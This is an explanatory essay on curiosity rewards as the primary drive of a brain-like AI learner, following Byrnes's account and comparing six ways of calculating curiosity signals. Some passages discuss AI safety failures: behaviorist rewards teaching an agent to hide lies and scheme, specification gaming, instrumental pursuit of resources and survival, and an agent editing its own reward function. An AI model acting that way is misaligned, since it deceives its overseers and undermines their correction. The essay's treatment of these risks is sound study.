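# Curiosity and Novelty Rewards as the Main Drive of a Brain-Like Learner

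## Why curiosity may be the first drive given to a brain-like learner

A curiosity reward is a score that a learning machine gets for finding something out. Researchers in artificial intelligence compute it from how new a situation is, how badly the machine predicted it, how much it changed the machine's beliefs, or how fast the machine's predictions are improving. They have mostly used such rewards as an aid, to keep a program exploring until it happens to find the task they care about.

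Curiosity could also be a machine's main drive if someone copied the way the human brain learns without working out how the brain produces affection or guilt. The result would be a brain-like learner, an artificial agent that learns and plans by methods similar to those of the human brain and starts out knowing almost nothing. It would still need something to pursue, and curiosity is the usual candidate. How rewards shape what such an agent comes to want would partly determine whether it gets stuck watching random noise, gathers resources, alters itself or disregards people.

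### Reward, value and a model of the world

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives a score for what happened, and changes so that it more often does the kind of thing that scored well. For a hungry toddler in a kitchen with a tin of biscuits on the counter, eating something sweet scores well and burning a finger scores badly. The reward function is the fixed rule that assigns these scores. The toddler did not choose it and cannot change it.

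The toddler has to learn the value function, by contrast, which estimates how much reward a situation or a plan will bring. Its estimates start out meaningless and improve through small corrections. Say a biscuit is worth 10 points, and each estimate moves halfway towards the value of whatever came next. The first time the toddler happens to get the lid off the tin, the open tin has an estimated value of 0, which rises to 5 when the biscuit follows. The second time, reaching for the lid leads to an open tin already worth 5, so the estimate for reaching rises from 0 to 2.5. The biscuit then raises the estimate for the open tin to 7.5. After some weeks, just seeing the tin is exciting. Engineers call this procedure temporal-difference learning, and the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone points out in an essay for the magazine Asterisk that some dopamine neurons respond much like its correction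 signal.

A capable learner also builds a world model, which predicts what follows from what. Our toddler has never stood on the counter, but knows that chairs slide, that they bear weight, and that standing higher brings more things within reach. The toddler combines these facts into a plan to push a chair to the counter and climb up, and starts moving the chair if the value function rates the plan highly. Nothing has been eaten yet, so the reward function has produced no score. *Reward Function Design* (Byrnes, 2025) explains that the reward function corrects the value function only after the agent has carried out a plan, which is too late for some plans, such as one to edit the reward function itself.

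The reward function may take up very little of the code and still strongly affect what a learner becomes good at. Byrnes's *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025) gives the example of AlphaZero, a program that taught itself board games. When a win scores +1 and a loss scores −1, training produces an expert at winning. If the signs are swapped, the same training produces an expert at losing, which in Reversi amounts to playing a different game.

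Suppose a robot in a kitchen gets one point for each biscuit it brings to the table. This reward is extrinsic because it is given for success at a task. If the robot instead gets points for finding cupboards whose contents it failed to predict, the reward is intrinsic because it depends on what the robot knows, regardless of whether the contents are useful. Toddlers seem to have both kinds of reward, and will pull every saucepan out of a drawer even with no prospect of food.

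### Byrnes's two subsystems

Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, has the most developed account of what a brain-like learner would inherit from the brain and what its builders would have to supply. In *Two subsystems* (2022, revised 2026), part of his *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, he sorts the parts of the brain by whether they learn from scratch, meaning that their outputs are useless early in life and become useful only after experience. He assigns more than 90% of the human brain by volume to this learning subsystem, including the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. The rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is the steering subsystem, which holds innate reflexes and sends the learning subsystem rewards and other teaching signals.

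On this account, squirrels and people have broadly similar learning machinery, but their brainstems reward very different things. A squirrel's brainstem rewards burying nuts in autumn, while a person's rewards social standing, among much else. Byrnes himself says this is oversimplified. He also thinks the amount of learning machinery matters. A region made up mostly of cortex and striatum takes up 87% of brain volume in humans, 79% in chimpanzees and 22% in frogs.

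The split explains why the brain processes sight twice. Mice run from an expanding dark shape overhead, because it may be a bird. Byrnes argues that evolution could not have built this reflex into the visual cortex, because the cortex learns its categories during life and the genome cannot specify in advance which neurons will come to represent a dark shape. So the steering subsystem has its own, cruder visual system in the superior colliculus, with detectors that the genome can wire directly to the escape reflex.

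The steering subsystem therefore has no circuits for nearly everything a person thinks about, such as debt or popularity. This is why Byrnes separates innate drives, the built-in components of the reward function, from goals. Wanting the biscuits that grandmother keeps for visitors is a goal that requires a good deal of learned knowledge, but the drives behind it are only hunger and a taste for sugar. *What AI can learn from hunger* (The Transmitter, 2026) also draws a lesson for AI safety from the way a few crude drives can govern a highly intelligent biological brain.

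An engineer who copied only the learning subsystem would need something to take the place of the steering subsystem. Jeff Hawkins, who also divides the brain in two and works on reproducing the cortex, has argued that such work is not dangerous because a cortex alone has no goals. Byrnes replies that nobody plans to run a cortex alone, since it would do nothing of interest. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* (2026), he gives the example of MuZero, a game-playing program that learns its own model of the game. If its reward were fixed at zero, it would produce random moves forever.

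### Which drives developers would build first

Byrnes sorts the candidates into three categories. Category A is whatever a steering subsystem must contain for general intelligence to develop. He lists a curiosity drive first, then a drive to attend to certain things, such as human speech, and then the signals that help set up the learning subsystem's architecture, with a question mark after each. Category B is everything else in the human steering subsystem, including hunger, pain, disgust, awe, and the social instincts that he thinks underlie love, guilt and the sense of fairness. Category C is anything else a programmer might invent, such as a drive to increase a bank account balance.

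He expects developers to build categories A and C and leave B for later. They cannot do without A. C is the obvious choice because an engineer who wants a robot to put biscuits on the table can simply reward it for doing so, which works well while the robot is fairly stupid. The social part of B requires knowing how the hypothalamus and brainstem produce sympathy or guilt. Neuroscientists have not worked this out, and a developer chasing impressive results has no need to wait for them. This forecast is based on how researchers behave now, and it would fail if companies came to see social drives as worth the delay.

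It would also fail if social drives turned out to belong in category A. Byrnes thinks they do not, mainly because people with unusual social drives still have general intelligence. He has known sociopaths who understood science and language and carried out elaborate plans, and he also cites autistic people, people with schizophrenia and a well-known patient without an amygdala. These cases show that intelligence survives large changes in social drives, but they are weaker evidence about a learner with no social drives at all. All of these people grew up and learned to talk in human company, and Byrnes grants that even the sociopaths he knew found people more interesting to manipulate than toys.

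Curiosity comes first in category A because of how learning starts. A robot that knows nothing moves at random and might go months without delivering a biscuit. Until it delivers one, its value function learns nothing from a reward for biscuits. A reward for surprises gives it something to learn from in the first minute, and it later builds plans from the knowledge it gains. Byrnes points to *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game that learning programs failed at for years until researchers found ways to make them explore, and to humans' apparently innate curiosity. He assumes that future systems will need the drive too, at least early in training. *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, questions whether a capable AI that felt no curiosity would see a reason to add it to itself.

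Byrnes doubts that curiosity would be enough by itself, since it doesn't direct the agent towards anything in particular. A curious agent could ignore the physical world and forever run Rule 110 in its head, a simple rule for updating rows of black and white cells that generates intricate patterns. The category therefore has a second item, a drive to pay attention to particular things. Newborn babies turn towards faces, and an engineer could imitate this with a bonus for attending to speech, which would only require a program that recognises speech. If these two drives really are most of category A, the blank would be easy to fill. Byrnes thinks a competent researcher might manage it in a few attempts, though he says it could also be very hard.

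### What is hypothesis and what is disputed

Anatomists agree that the hypothalamus and the cortex exist and differ, but most of the rest of Byrnes's account is a proposal. The claim that the cortex learns from scratch has serious opponents. Byrnes himself lists evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker, who think the mind comes with specialised innate modules; the cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum; and people who describe evolution as "pretraining" the brain. He counts the computational neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly, Hawkins and many people who build computer models of the cortex among the claim's supporters.

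Byrnes contrasted a person, who learns to drive in about a week, with self-driving cars, which took experts many years and billions of dollars. A commenter on *We need a field of Reward Function Design* replied that learner drivers bring an evolved visual system and years of everyday experience to a road network that other people have spent a century adapting to human abilities. If so, the example is weak evidence about reward functions, and a machine starting from nothing, with curiosity to guide it, has much further to go than the comparison suggests. When asked whether the brain does reinforcement learning at all, Byrnes called this "definitely controversial" and said that much of the disagreement depends on how broadly the term is defined.

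Marblestone, who is sympathetic to the theory, writes in Asterisk that it is "far from validated in its details", though he reports some encouraging findings. Fei Chen and colleagues found in 2023 that a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's distinct cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, as one would expect if evolution had put most of its specific instructions there. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, each feeding its own compartment of the learning centre, so even a small brain has many separate teaching signals. Neither finding settles whether the cortex starts out blank. A region with few cell types could still start out with useful wiring.

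The largest disagreement is over whether anyone will build a brain-like learner before something else makes the question moot. Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) estimates that more than 95% of people working on AI alignment, safety and governance think about the future in terms of large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots. Byrnes expects a different kind of system to reach superintelligence, and maintained this view in *My AGI safety research* (4 December 2026), writing that the cortex's learning algorithm is different from language models and more powerful. Marblestone concludes that if the majority is right, Byrnes's model has little relevance to AI safety.

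### Rewards that depend on what the agent is thinking

Most reward functions depend only on an agent's visible behaviour and the state of the world. Byrnes (2025), in *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming*, calls such rewards "behaviorist", after the school of psychology that refused to discuss thoughts. Examples include a reward for winning at chess and a point for each biscuit. Non-behaviorist rewards also depend on what is going on inside the agent, and Byrnes names curiosity as one of the rare examples in ordinary AI research.

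The kitchen robot opens a drawer on Monday and finds spoons, then opens the same drawer in the same way on Tuesday. The two days would look identical on film, and a reward for biscuits would be zero both times. A reward for surprise would be high on Monday but close to zero on Tuesday, because by then the robot expects spoons. An onlooker could not calculate the surprise reward without access to the robot's predictions. A novelty reward that depends only on how many times the robot has opened each drawer is a borderline case, because an onlooker could calculate it by keeping count. Byrnes still groups novelty rewards with curiosity.

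Something comparable happens in young songbirds, which memorise an older bird's song and practise until they match it. Asterisk describes dopamine neurons that fire according to how close each note comes to the remembered version, so the comparison takes place inside the bird.

Byrnes cares about the distinction because he thinks behaviorist rewards go wrong in a predictable way. An agent is penalized for lying only when somebody catches the lie, so it learns to avoid getting caught. He believes human compassion works differently, since the thought of a friend in pain hurts even when the friend is far away, and he hopes rewards of that sort can make brain-like systems safe. Curiosity is also a reward of that sort, but *The technical alignment problem* (2022, revised 2026) describes it as making safety harder.

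### Terms for what can go wrong

Specification gaming means scoring well under the reward function in a way its designer did not want. A robot that earns a point whenever a biscuit arrives at the table may repeatedly carry the same biscuit away and back. Byrnes gives the example of a program playing the boat-racing game *Coast Runners*, which piled up points by going in circles while on fire instead of following the course.

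In goal misgeneralization, the learned value function favours something in a new situation that the reward function or the designer would not. According to Byrnes, the clearest examples come from people. Many refuse a highly addictive drug because their value function rates the plan of taking it as bad, even though the drug would score very well under the brain's reward function.

Instrumental convergence is the tendency of many different goals to require the same means, such as resources and continued operation. *Instrumental Convergence*, a page on the *If Anyone Builds It* website, compares this to drivers who are going to different places but nearly all have to stop for fuel. Byrnes does not think every motivation produces this tendency. He links it to preferences about how the world will be weeks or months ahead, which leave time for acquired resources to become useful.

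Curiosity fits the first two terms less neatly than biscuits do. Byrnes observes that the two are harder to tell apart when the reward is for thoughts. Designers also usually reward surprise for the competence that comes from seeking it, rather than for its own sake. A robot that tips flour on the floor to see how it falls is doing exactly what its reward function rewards, and one could call that either gaming or success.

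Curiosity is the primary drive of a brain-like learner if it supplies most of the reward while the agent's values form, so that the initial value function comes mainly from the experience of finding things out. Other rewards may be present, such as a penalty for breaking things or a bonus for listening to speech, and the designers may later remove the curiosity reward. A robot that learned its values from fetching biscuits, with a little curiosity added to get it to explore, would not meet this definition.

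## How curiosity rewards are calculated

A designer who gives an agent a curiosity reward usually adds it to whatever else the agent earns. The total at each step is

r = rᵉ + β rⁱ

where rᵉ is the extrinsic reward, rⁱ is the curiosity reward, and β is a number that the designer picks to set how much curiosity counts. When curiosity is the primary drive, rᵉ is zero or small while the agent's values form, so what the agent comes to want depends mostly on how its designer calculates rⁱ. Researchers have six main ways of doing this, and the choice among them can send the same robot to different parts of the kitchen.

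An example with two coins shows the differences. A screen on the kitchen wall shows flips of a coin that the robot knows to be fair. Beside it is a box containing a bent coin that lands heads either 90% or 10% of the time, and the robot considers these two possibilities equally likely. For each flip, it can either watch the screen or shake the box. The only thing left for the robot to learn is which way the coin in the box is bent. On the first flip, though, heads and tails are equally likely for both coins.

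### Counting visits

The simplest method is a tally. The agent adds one to a table entry N(s) each time it finds itself in situation s, and earns

β / √N(s)

With β set to 1, a first visit earns 1 point, a second 0.71 and a hundredth 0.10, so the agent learns to seek out places it has rarely visited. The formula uses a square root because the likely error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of observations. The bonus therefore falls about as fast as the agent's estimates improve. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2016) takes the formula from a 2008 algorithm by Strehl and Littman. That algorithm counts each action in each situation separately and has a mathematical bound on how far the agent falls short of the best possible behaviour.

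With a tally, each of the two coins has its own entry in the table and earns a reward of 1 on its first flip, 0.71 on its second and 0.10 on its 100th, regardless of how much there is to learn from it.

Tables stop working outside small artificial worlds, because a camera almost never takes the same picture twice. Even without a camera, the tables become enormous. In *VIME*, Houthooft, Chen and colleagues (2016) give the example of a simulated walking robot whose situation and action together take 26 numbers to describe. If the designer divides each number's values into just ten ranges, the table needs 10²⁶ entries.

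Bellemare and colleagues get round this with a pseudo-count, which they derive from a density model. This is a program that estimates how probable each picture is, given the pictures so far. Let ρ be the probability it gives to a picture, and ρ′ the probability it would give to the same picture after training on it once more. If the model were a plain tally, with a count of N̂ out of a total of n̂, then ρ would equal N̂/n̂ and ρ′ would equal (N̂ + 1)/(n̂ + 1). Solving the two equations for N̂ gives

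N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

Suppose the robot has looked into ten drawers, two of which held spoons. A plain tally gives spoons a probability of 0.2, and another drawer of spoons would raise it to 3/11. From these two probabilities, the formula returns 2, the correct count. The robot then finds a drawer of forks for the first time. Because forks look rather like spoons, a density model might give them a probability of 0.05, and 0.10 after training on them. The pseudo-count is then 0.9, so the robot treats the forks as something it has seen about once before. Bellemare and colleagues used a bonus of 0.05/√(N̂ + 0.01), where the 0.01 keeps the reward finite for something completely new.

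One test of the method used *Freeway*, a game in which a chicken crosses a busy road. The pseudo-count for reaching the far side was almost zero the first time, then grew in step with the real count but stayed well below it. By the end, the chicken had reached the far side 1,285 times and been at its starting position about 140,000 times.

The density model determines what the agent treats as new. If the model gives every arrangement of spoons a separate probability, the robot can keep earning rewards by rearranging spoons. *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2022) notes that pseudo-counts need a powerful model that learns strictly as the pictures arrive and always assigns a picture a higher probability after training on it.

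Other methods count with less computation. In *CDE* (2025), a method for training language models, the program summarizes each answer as a list of numbers, multiplies the list by a random matrix and keeps only the plus and minus signs. Similar answers tend to produce the same string of signs, and the program counts how often each string occurs. *Count Counts* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses random numbers in another way. Each time the agent reaches a situation, the program draws a random row of +1s and −1s and trains a network to predict that row from the situation. Because the rows are random, the network's best prediction is the average of all the rows drawn for that situation so far. After one visit, every number in the average is +1 or −1, and its square is 1. After 100 visits, the +1s and −1s have mostly cancelled out, and the average square is about 1/100. The average square of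 the network's output therefore estimates 1/N, where N is the number of visits, without a table of counts.

### Errors in prediction

Instead of counting, an agent can predict what will happen next and earn the amount by which it was wrong. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, write the reward as

r = −log p(next observation | present observation, action)

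which information theorists call surprisal. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit, so an event with a probability of one half carries 1 bit of surprise and an event with a probability of one quarter carries 2. Many programs make a single best guess instead of giving probabilities. Their designers use the squared distance between the guess and the outcome, which measures the same thing if errors follow a bell curve of fixed width.

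The robot earns 1 bit for every flip on the screen, because a fair coin never becomes more predictable. It also earns 1 bit for the box's first flip. If that flip is heads, the robot becomes 90% confident that the coin favours heads, so it expects heads next time with a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. A second heads would earn 0.29 bits and a tails 2.47 bits, for an average of 0.68. By the hundredth flip, the robot knows which way the coin is biased, and the average has settled at 0.47 bits, because a coin that lands one way 90% of the time is still partly unpredictable.

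From the second flip onwards, this reward favours the screen. A robot that maximises it will abandon the half-understood box to watch the flips, even though it has nothing left to learn about them. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem, after a television showing static.

Raw camera pictures make matters worse, since they are full of things that are hard to predict and don't matter. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, give the example of leaves in a breeze. No program can predict where every leaf will be, so an agent that predicts pixels stays curious about leaves forever. Their Intrinsic Curiosity Module makes its predictions about a summary of the picture instead:

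1. An encoder turns each picture s into a short list of numbers φ(s), which they call features. Their version has 288.
2. An inverse model looks at the features before and after an action and guesses what the action was. The encoder and the inverse model train together to make this guess accurate.
3. A forward model takes the features before the action, and the action itself, and predicts the features afterwards.
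4. The reward is the forward model's squared error, (η/2)‖φ̂(sₜ₊₁) − φ(sₜ₊₁)‖², where η sets the scale.

The second step filters out the leaves. Their positions don't help identify the agent's last action, so the encoder isn't trained to record them.

This module's reward for each coin depends on whether the robot causes the flips. If the screen runs by itself, its picture reveals nothing about the robot's last action, so the encoder can leave it out, and the reward for watching drops towards zero. But shaking the box can turn the coin over, so a changed coin is a clue that the robot shook it. The encoder therefore keeps the coin, and the robot continues to get a small reward for surprise long after it has learned which way the coin is bent.

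Pathak and colleagues wanted the features to cover whatever the agent controls, and anything else that can affect it, such as a car with another driver. Features learned by guessing the agent's own action capture what it controls well, but may not capture the other things that affect it. Burda and colleagues note that such features may leave out important things that the agent cannot immediately influence. In a kitchen, this could include much of what other people do.

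Burda and colleagues compared inverse-model features with three alternatives. Raw pixels leave nothing out, but there are so many that small irrelevant details may account for most of the prediction error. A network with fixed random connections summarizes pictures the same way throughout training, but may lose important information. An autoencoder, a network that learns to compress pictures and restore them, loses less information but may also keep noise. Autoencoder and inverse-model features both change during training, so part of the agent's surprise comes from changes in how it describes what it sees.

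### Imitating a random network

Random network distillation, or RND, keeps the idea of a prediction error but changes what the agent has to predict. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, wanted a problem whose answer never depends on chance. They set the connections of one neural network at random and never change them. This target network f turns any picture x into a fixed list of arbitrary numbers. A second network, the predictor f̂, trains on the pictures the agent comes across and learns to produce the same numbers. The bonus is its remaining error:

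r = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

The target's numbers are arbitrary, but the predictor gets them right only for pictures like those it has practised on, so its error measures how unfamiliar a picture is. The researchers tested this on handwritten digits by training the predictor mostly on zeros, with a varying number of examples of one other digit. The more examples of that digit it had trained on, the lower its error on fresh ones. Ordinary training in this test also did not teach the predictor to copy the target perfectly, which is an obvious concern because its error would then no longer distinguish new pictures from familiar ones.

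Burda and colleagues list four reasons a prediction can be wrong. The agent may have seen too few examples, the outcome may be random, the model may lack necessary information or be too simple, or training may have failed to find the best version of the model. Only the shortage of examples is a good reason to explore. RND avoids errors from randomness and inadequate models because the target always produces the same output for the same picture and the predictor is capable of matching it.

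The predictor has only four coin pictures to learn, heads and tails on the screen and heads and tails in the box. The size of the bonus depends on the networks. Suppose, for example, that a new picture earns 1 point and that each sighting halves the predictor's error on that picture without affecting the others. The first flip of either coin then earns 1 point. On the second flip, the screen earns 0.5 if the same face comes up and 1 if it doesn't, for an average of 0.75. The box averages 0.59, because its coin is more likely to land on the same face twice. By flip 100, both average less than 0.001. This is an improvement on plain prediction error because the robot eventually loses interest in the screen, although the screen earns slightly more than the box before then. A television showing static is a harder case, because every frame is a new picture.

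This reward encourages an agent to seek things it has not seen before. The formula does not include the agent's actions, so discovering what an oven dial does is rewarded only if the result looks unfamiliar. The bonus is also only a rough measure of how often the agent has encountered a situation. *Exploration and Anti-Exploration with Distributional Random Network Distillation* (2024) reports that equally new situations can have quite different bonuses at the start of training, and that after long training the bonuses no longer match how often the agent has visited each situation.

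### Information gain

Both coins surprise the robot, but only the box can change what it believes. Information gain is a measure of that change. The agent gives a probability to each account θ of how the world might work, and revises these probabilities by Bayes' rule whenever it observes something. Houthooft and colleagues reward it for the divergence between its beliefs after the observation and its beliefs before:

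r = Σ p_after(θ) log₂ [p_after(θ) / p_before(θ)]

The sum runs over every hypothesis the agent considers. The robot starts with a probability of 0.5 for each way the coin might be bent. After one heads, the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, and the reward is 0.9 log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.5) = 0.531 bits. The reward for tails would be the same. For the screen, the robot has only one hypothesis, that the coin is fair. No flip can change that hypothesis's probability, so the reward is always 0.

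An agent needs to know an action's expected gain before choosing it. *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues, 2020) traces this idea to the statistician Dennis Lindley's 1956 work on the design of experiments. The paper calculates the expected gain as the agent's total uncertainty about the next observation, minus the uncertainty that would remain if it already knew how the world works. For the screen, this is 1 − 1 = 0 bits. For the box, it is 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits on the first flip and 0.680 − 0.469 = 0.211 bits on the second. By the hundredth flip, it is far below a billionth of a bit. However often the robot shakes the box, it can expect to gain no more than 1 bit in total, because it began with a single yes-or-no question.

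A particular run of flips can earn more than that. If the box shows heads and then tails, the robot earns 0.531 bits followed by 0.737, even though it returns to the even odds it started with. The robot is rewarded for changes in its beliefs, including those that leave it less certain. If it were rewarded for the reduction in uncertainty instead, it would receive −0.531 bits for the second flip. The two rewards are equal only when averaged over all possible results of the flip.

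An agent that maximises information gain does experiments whose results would distinguish between the explanations it treats as plausible. This is closer to what people usually mean by curiosity than counting or surprise is. The exact calculation is impractical for a neural network, which has too many possible settings. In *VIME*, Houthooft and colleagues give each connection in the network a bell curve of possible strengths instead of a single value. After each step, they calculate how far the new observation would shift and narrow these curves, then divide the result by its typical recent size to keep the reward on a steady scale.

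Information gain is mathematically linked to visit counts. Bellemare and colleagues proved that for certain density models, the information gained from a picture is never more than 1/N̂, so a bonus of 1/√N̂ should make an agent explore at least as much as a bonus for information gain would. They also cite a result by Kolter and Ng that no bonus shrinking as fast as 1/N can guarantee nearly optimal behaviour. An agent with a task to do may therefore explore too little if its only bonus is information gain. But the extra exploration from a count-based bonus can be wasted effort, as with the screen, where the bonus keeps rewarding the robot for flips that tell it nothing.

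### Disagreement among models

An approximation that takes less computation is to train several models and reward the agent when their predictions differ. *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement* (Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta, 2019) uses five models. Each starts from different random settings and trains on a different random sample of the agent's experience, and the reward is the variance of their predictions. The variance is high in new situations and falls once the models have trained on enough similar experience for their predictions to agree.

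If five of ten models of the box give heads a 90% probability and the other five give it 10%, their disagreement, measured as the variance of their predictions, is 0.16. It falls to 0.058 if nine of the ten give heads 90% after the first flip, and to zero once all ten agree. With heads counted as 1 and tails as 0, the squared prediction error on the same flips averages 0.25, 0.148 and 0.09. It is 0.09 higher each time because it includes the error that would remain even with perfect knowledge of the coin, which disagreement leaves out. On the screen, all ten models predict 0.5 from the start, so disagreement is zero while the squared error stays at 0.25. Models built without the information that the coin is fair would disagree at first, then converge on the average of the flips they had seen.

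Sekar and colleagues derive this approximation by assuming the same amount of randomness everywhere. Where the randomness varies, disagreement measures only what the agent could learn about the average outcome. So a robot with this reward would have little reason to find out whether an oven that averages 180 degrees holds steady or fluctuates widely.

An agent can calculate the disagreement among its models for actions it has only imagined, because the variance in their predictions depends only on the present situation and the action under consideration. Surprise depends on what happens, so the agent can calculate it only after acting, and by the time it has learned to return to a surprising place, the place may no longer be surprising. In Plan2Explore, Sekar and colleagues' system, the agent trains a world model on its experience so far, imagines many courses of action inside it, learns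 to choose those where the models' predictions would differ most, and then carries them out to collect new data. A brain-like learner could do something similar when deciding whether to push a chair to the counter.

### Learning progress and compression progress

Jürgen Schmidhuber, one of the first researchers to build artificial curiosity, started with a reward for prediction error in 1990. Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, looks back on this as optimistic, because it took for granted that a predictor improves wherever its error is high. In 1991 he switched to rewarding the improvement itself. If eₙ is the agent's error about some event, and eₙ₊₁ is its error about the same event after learning something new, the learning progress is

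eₙ − eₙ₊₁

Compression progress is a more general version of this. A good predictor can also store the past in fewer bits, since it needs to write down only what it failed to predict. Write C(p, h) for the number of bits that a compressor p needs to store the agent's entire history h. The reward is the number of bits that learning has saved:

r = C(p_old, h) − C(p_new, h)

Schmidhuber runs two processes in parallel. In one, the agent acts and records everything. In the other, a program measures how well the current compressor compresses the recorded history, tries to improve the compressor, and measures the new version on the same history. The agent's reward is the difference between the two measurements. Both must use the same history, because otherwise the agent could earn rewards simply by moving somewhere more predictable.

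When the box first shows heads, the robot's old predictor needs 1 bit to store the result. The new predictor assigns heads a probability of 0.82 and needs only 0.29 bits, so the robot earns a reward of 0.71. On the second flip, the saving is calculated over both results and averages 0.33 bits. By the hundredth flip, the predictor has stopped changing and the saving is practically zero. The robot's predictor for the screen never changes, so the robot earns no reward for watching it.

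In Schmidhuber's account, a dark room and a screen full of static are both boring because the agent can't get much better at compressing either. It already compresses the view of the dark room almost perfectly, and the static can't be compressed. The agent therefore learns to seek out observations that it doesn't yet understand but soon could. It can also earn rewards without moving, by finding a better explanation of old observations. What counts as noise depends on the learner. A program that only studies which digits tend to follow which treats the digits of π as random, although a short program can generate all of them.

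Re-examining the entire history is slow, and the reward may arrive long after the action that earned it. In 2017, Pathak and colleagues wrote that there was no feasible way to measure learning progress, which is partly why they worked on better features instead. Simpler measures did exist for small problems. *Exploration Strategies in Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes a 2007 method by Oudeyer and colleagues for robots, which splits the robot's experience into regions and compares each region's average error over a recent period with its average over an earlier one.

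Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, use two networks. The first predicts the next observation. The second predicts how large the first one's error would have been before its latest round of training. The reward is

r = (predicted earlier error) − (actual error now)

with both errors on a logarithmic scale. To train the second network, the program keeps a queue of recent errors and retrains both networks at regular intervals. The errors in the queue date from before the latest update, so the second network always lags one round behind. A screen of coin flips gives the first network the same error before and after training. The second network learns to expect that error, and the reward is zero.

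Hou and colleagues show that a single comparison with a saved copy of the old predictor can come out negative even when the agent has learned something. They also prove that, under certain assumptions about the noise, their reward is at least a fixed multiple of the information gain and is zero only when the gain is zero. They call the reward a "monotone indicator" of information gain, which slightly overstates the result, because a lower limit on the reward does not guarantee that a larger gain always produces a larger reward.

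Learning progress and information gain are closely related. Schmidhuber and colleagues used the divergence between old and new beliefs as a reward in 1995. Houthooft and colleagues later showed that, with perfect belief updating, compression progress is the same divergence with the old and new beliefs swapped. They noticed no significant difference between the two in experiments.

The table shows the robot's average reward on flips 1, 2 and 100. The units differ between rows, so the figures can be compared only within a row.

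| Signal | Screen | Box |
|---|---|---|
| Visit count (β = 1) | 1, 0.71, 0.10 | 1, 0.71, 0.10 |
| Prediction error (bits) | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0.68, 0.47 |
| Random network distillation (error halves with each sighting) | 1, 0.75, about 0 | 1, 0.59, about 0 |
| Information gain (bits) | 0, 0, 0 | 0.531, 0.211, about 0 |
| Disagreement (variance) | 0, 0, 0 | 0.16, 0.058, about 0 |
| Compression progress (bits saved) | 0, 0, 0 | 0.71, 0.33, about 0 |

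### Signals in use in 2025 and 2026

All of these signals are still used, in different fields. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) describes RND as widely used and treats it as the baseline to beat. *InDRiVE* (2025) trains a driving world model with disagreement as the reward, and compares this with the Intrinsic Curiosity Module and RND on the same system. *Learning to See through Action* (2026) uses a curiosity signal from a world model to steer a robot towards experiences that will improve its vision. *Online Reward-Punishment Learning from Fixed-Channel Perceptual Event Streams without Environment Rewards* (2026) notes that, to cope with noise, recent work rewards learning progress instead of raw error.

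Researchers who train language models mostly reward novelty, largely because other curiosity rewards take more computing resources. Zhang and colleagues reject ensembles because an ensemble would need several copies of an already huge network. *ExTra* (2026) uses an existing program that turns sentences into lists of numbers to measure how far apart two pieces of reasoning are in meaning, so nothing extra has to be trained.

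Zhang and colleagues have another reason for counting. When a language model works on a mathematics problem, each new word is added to the text so far, so the effects of its actions are already known. The only uncertainty is about which lines of reasoning will turn out to be right, and they use the rarity of a passage as a stand-in for that uncertainty. For an answer with 100 steps, each with an uncertainty of 1, they take the square root of the sum of the squares, which gives 10. Adding the bonuses step by step would give 100 and favour long answers for their length.

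In *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026), including Schmidhuber, object to calling such methods curious. One method they criticize is *CDE*, which also gives a bonus for answers to which the model assigns low probability. This bonus makes the output more varied, but the model learns nothing about how the world responds to that output. They would call a system curious only if it predicts its surroundings, improves those predictions as it goes, chooses actions to improve them, and retains what it learned. A brain-like learner of the kind Byrnes describes could meet all these conditions, since it keeps updating a world model while it acts.

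Three recent systems calculate curiosity rewards in different ways. WorldLLM keeps a list of plain-English hypotheses about how its environment behaves. Prediction error worked best as its reward, and learning progress did worse because it was hard to estimate. SENSEI seeks out situations where its world model is uncertain. AutoDiscovery has a language model rate how likely a hypothesis is to be true before and after an experiment on real data, and rewards the change in that rating, a method based on information gain.

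### Fading and cost

Most designers want the reward to disappear eventually. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that a bonus should fade to zero once the agent understands its surroundings, because a lasting bonus can pull the agent away from the best way of doing its task. That is good advice for an agent with a task. If curiosity is the main drive, fading moves the agent on to something else, and an agent that has exhausted its surroundings has little reward left to gain there. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) suggests combining reward signals, because each typically fails in its own way and some may compensate for others.

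The computation needed for a curiosity reward varies a good deal with the details of the method. In *Variational Dynamic for Self-Supervised Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the Intrinsic Curiosity Module needed 4.86 million parameters and an ensemble needed 26.47 million. But Sekar and colleagues found that an ensemble of small models added little to the computation already needed to train their world model.

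| Signal | What it rewards | When it fades | What it costs to compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit count | Being in situations the agent has seldom visited | With every visit, whether or not there is anything left to learn | A table in small worlds; otherwise a density model, a hash code or an extra network |
| Prediction error | Outcomes the agent failed to predict | When the outcome becomes predictable, so never for pure chance | One forward model, plus an encoder and inverse model for learned features |
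| Random network distillation | Pictures unlike those the agent has seen | As the predictor learns to match the target on similar pictures | Two networks, only one of which needs training |
| Information gain | Observations that change the agent's beliefs about how the world works | When those beliefs settle | Exact only in small worlds; otherwise a network with a range of values for each connection |
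| Disagreement | Actions whose results the models predict differently | When the models converge, even if only on an average | Several models, but no need to act first |
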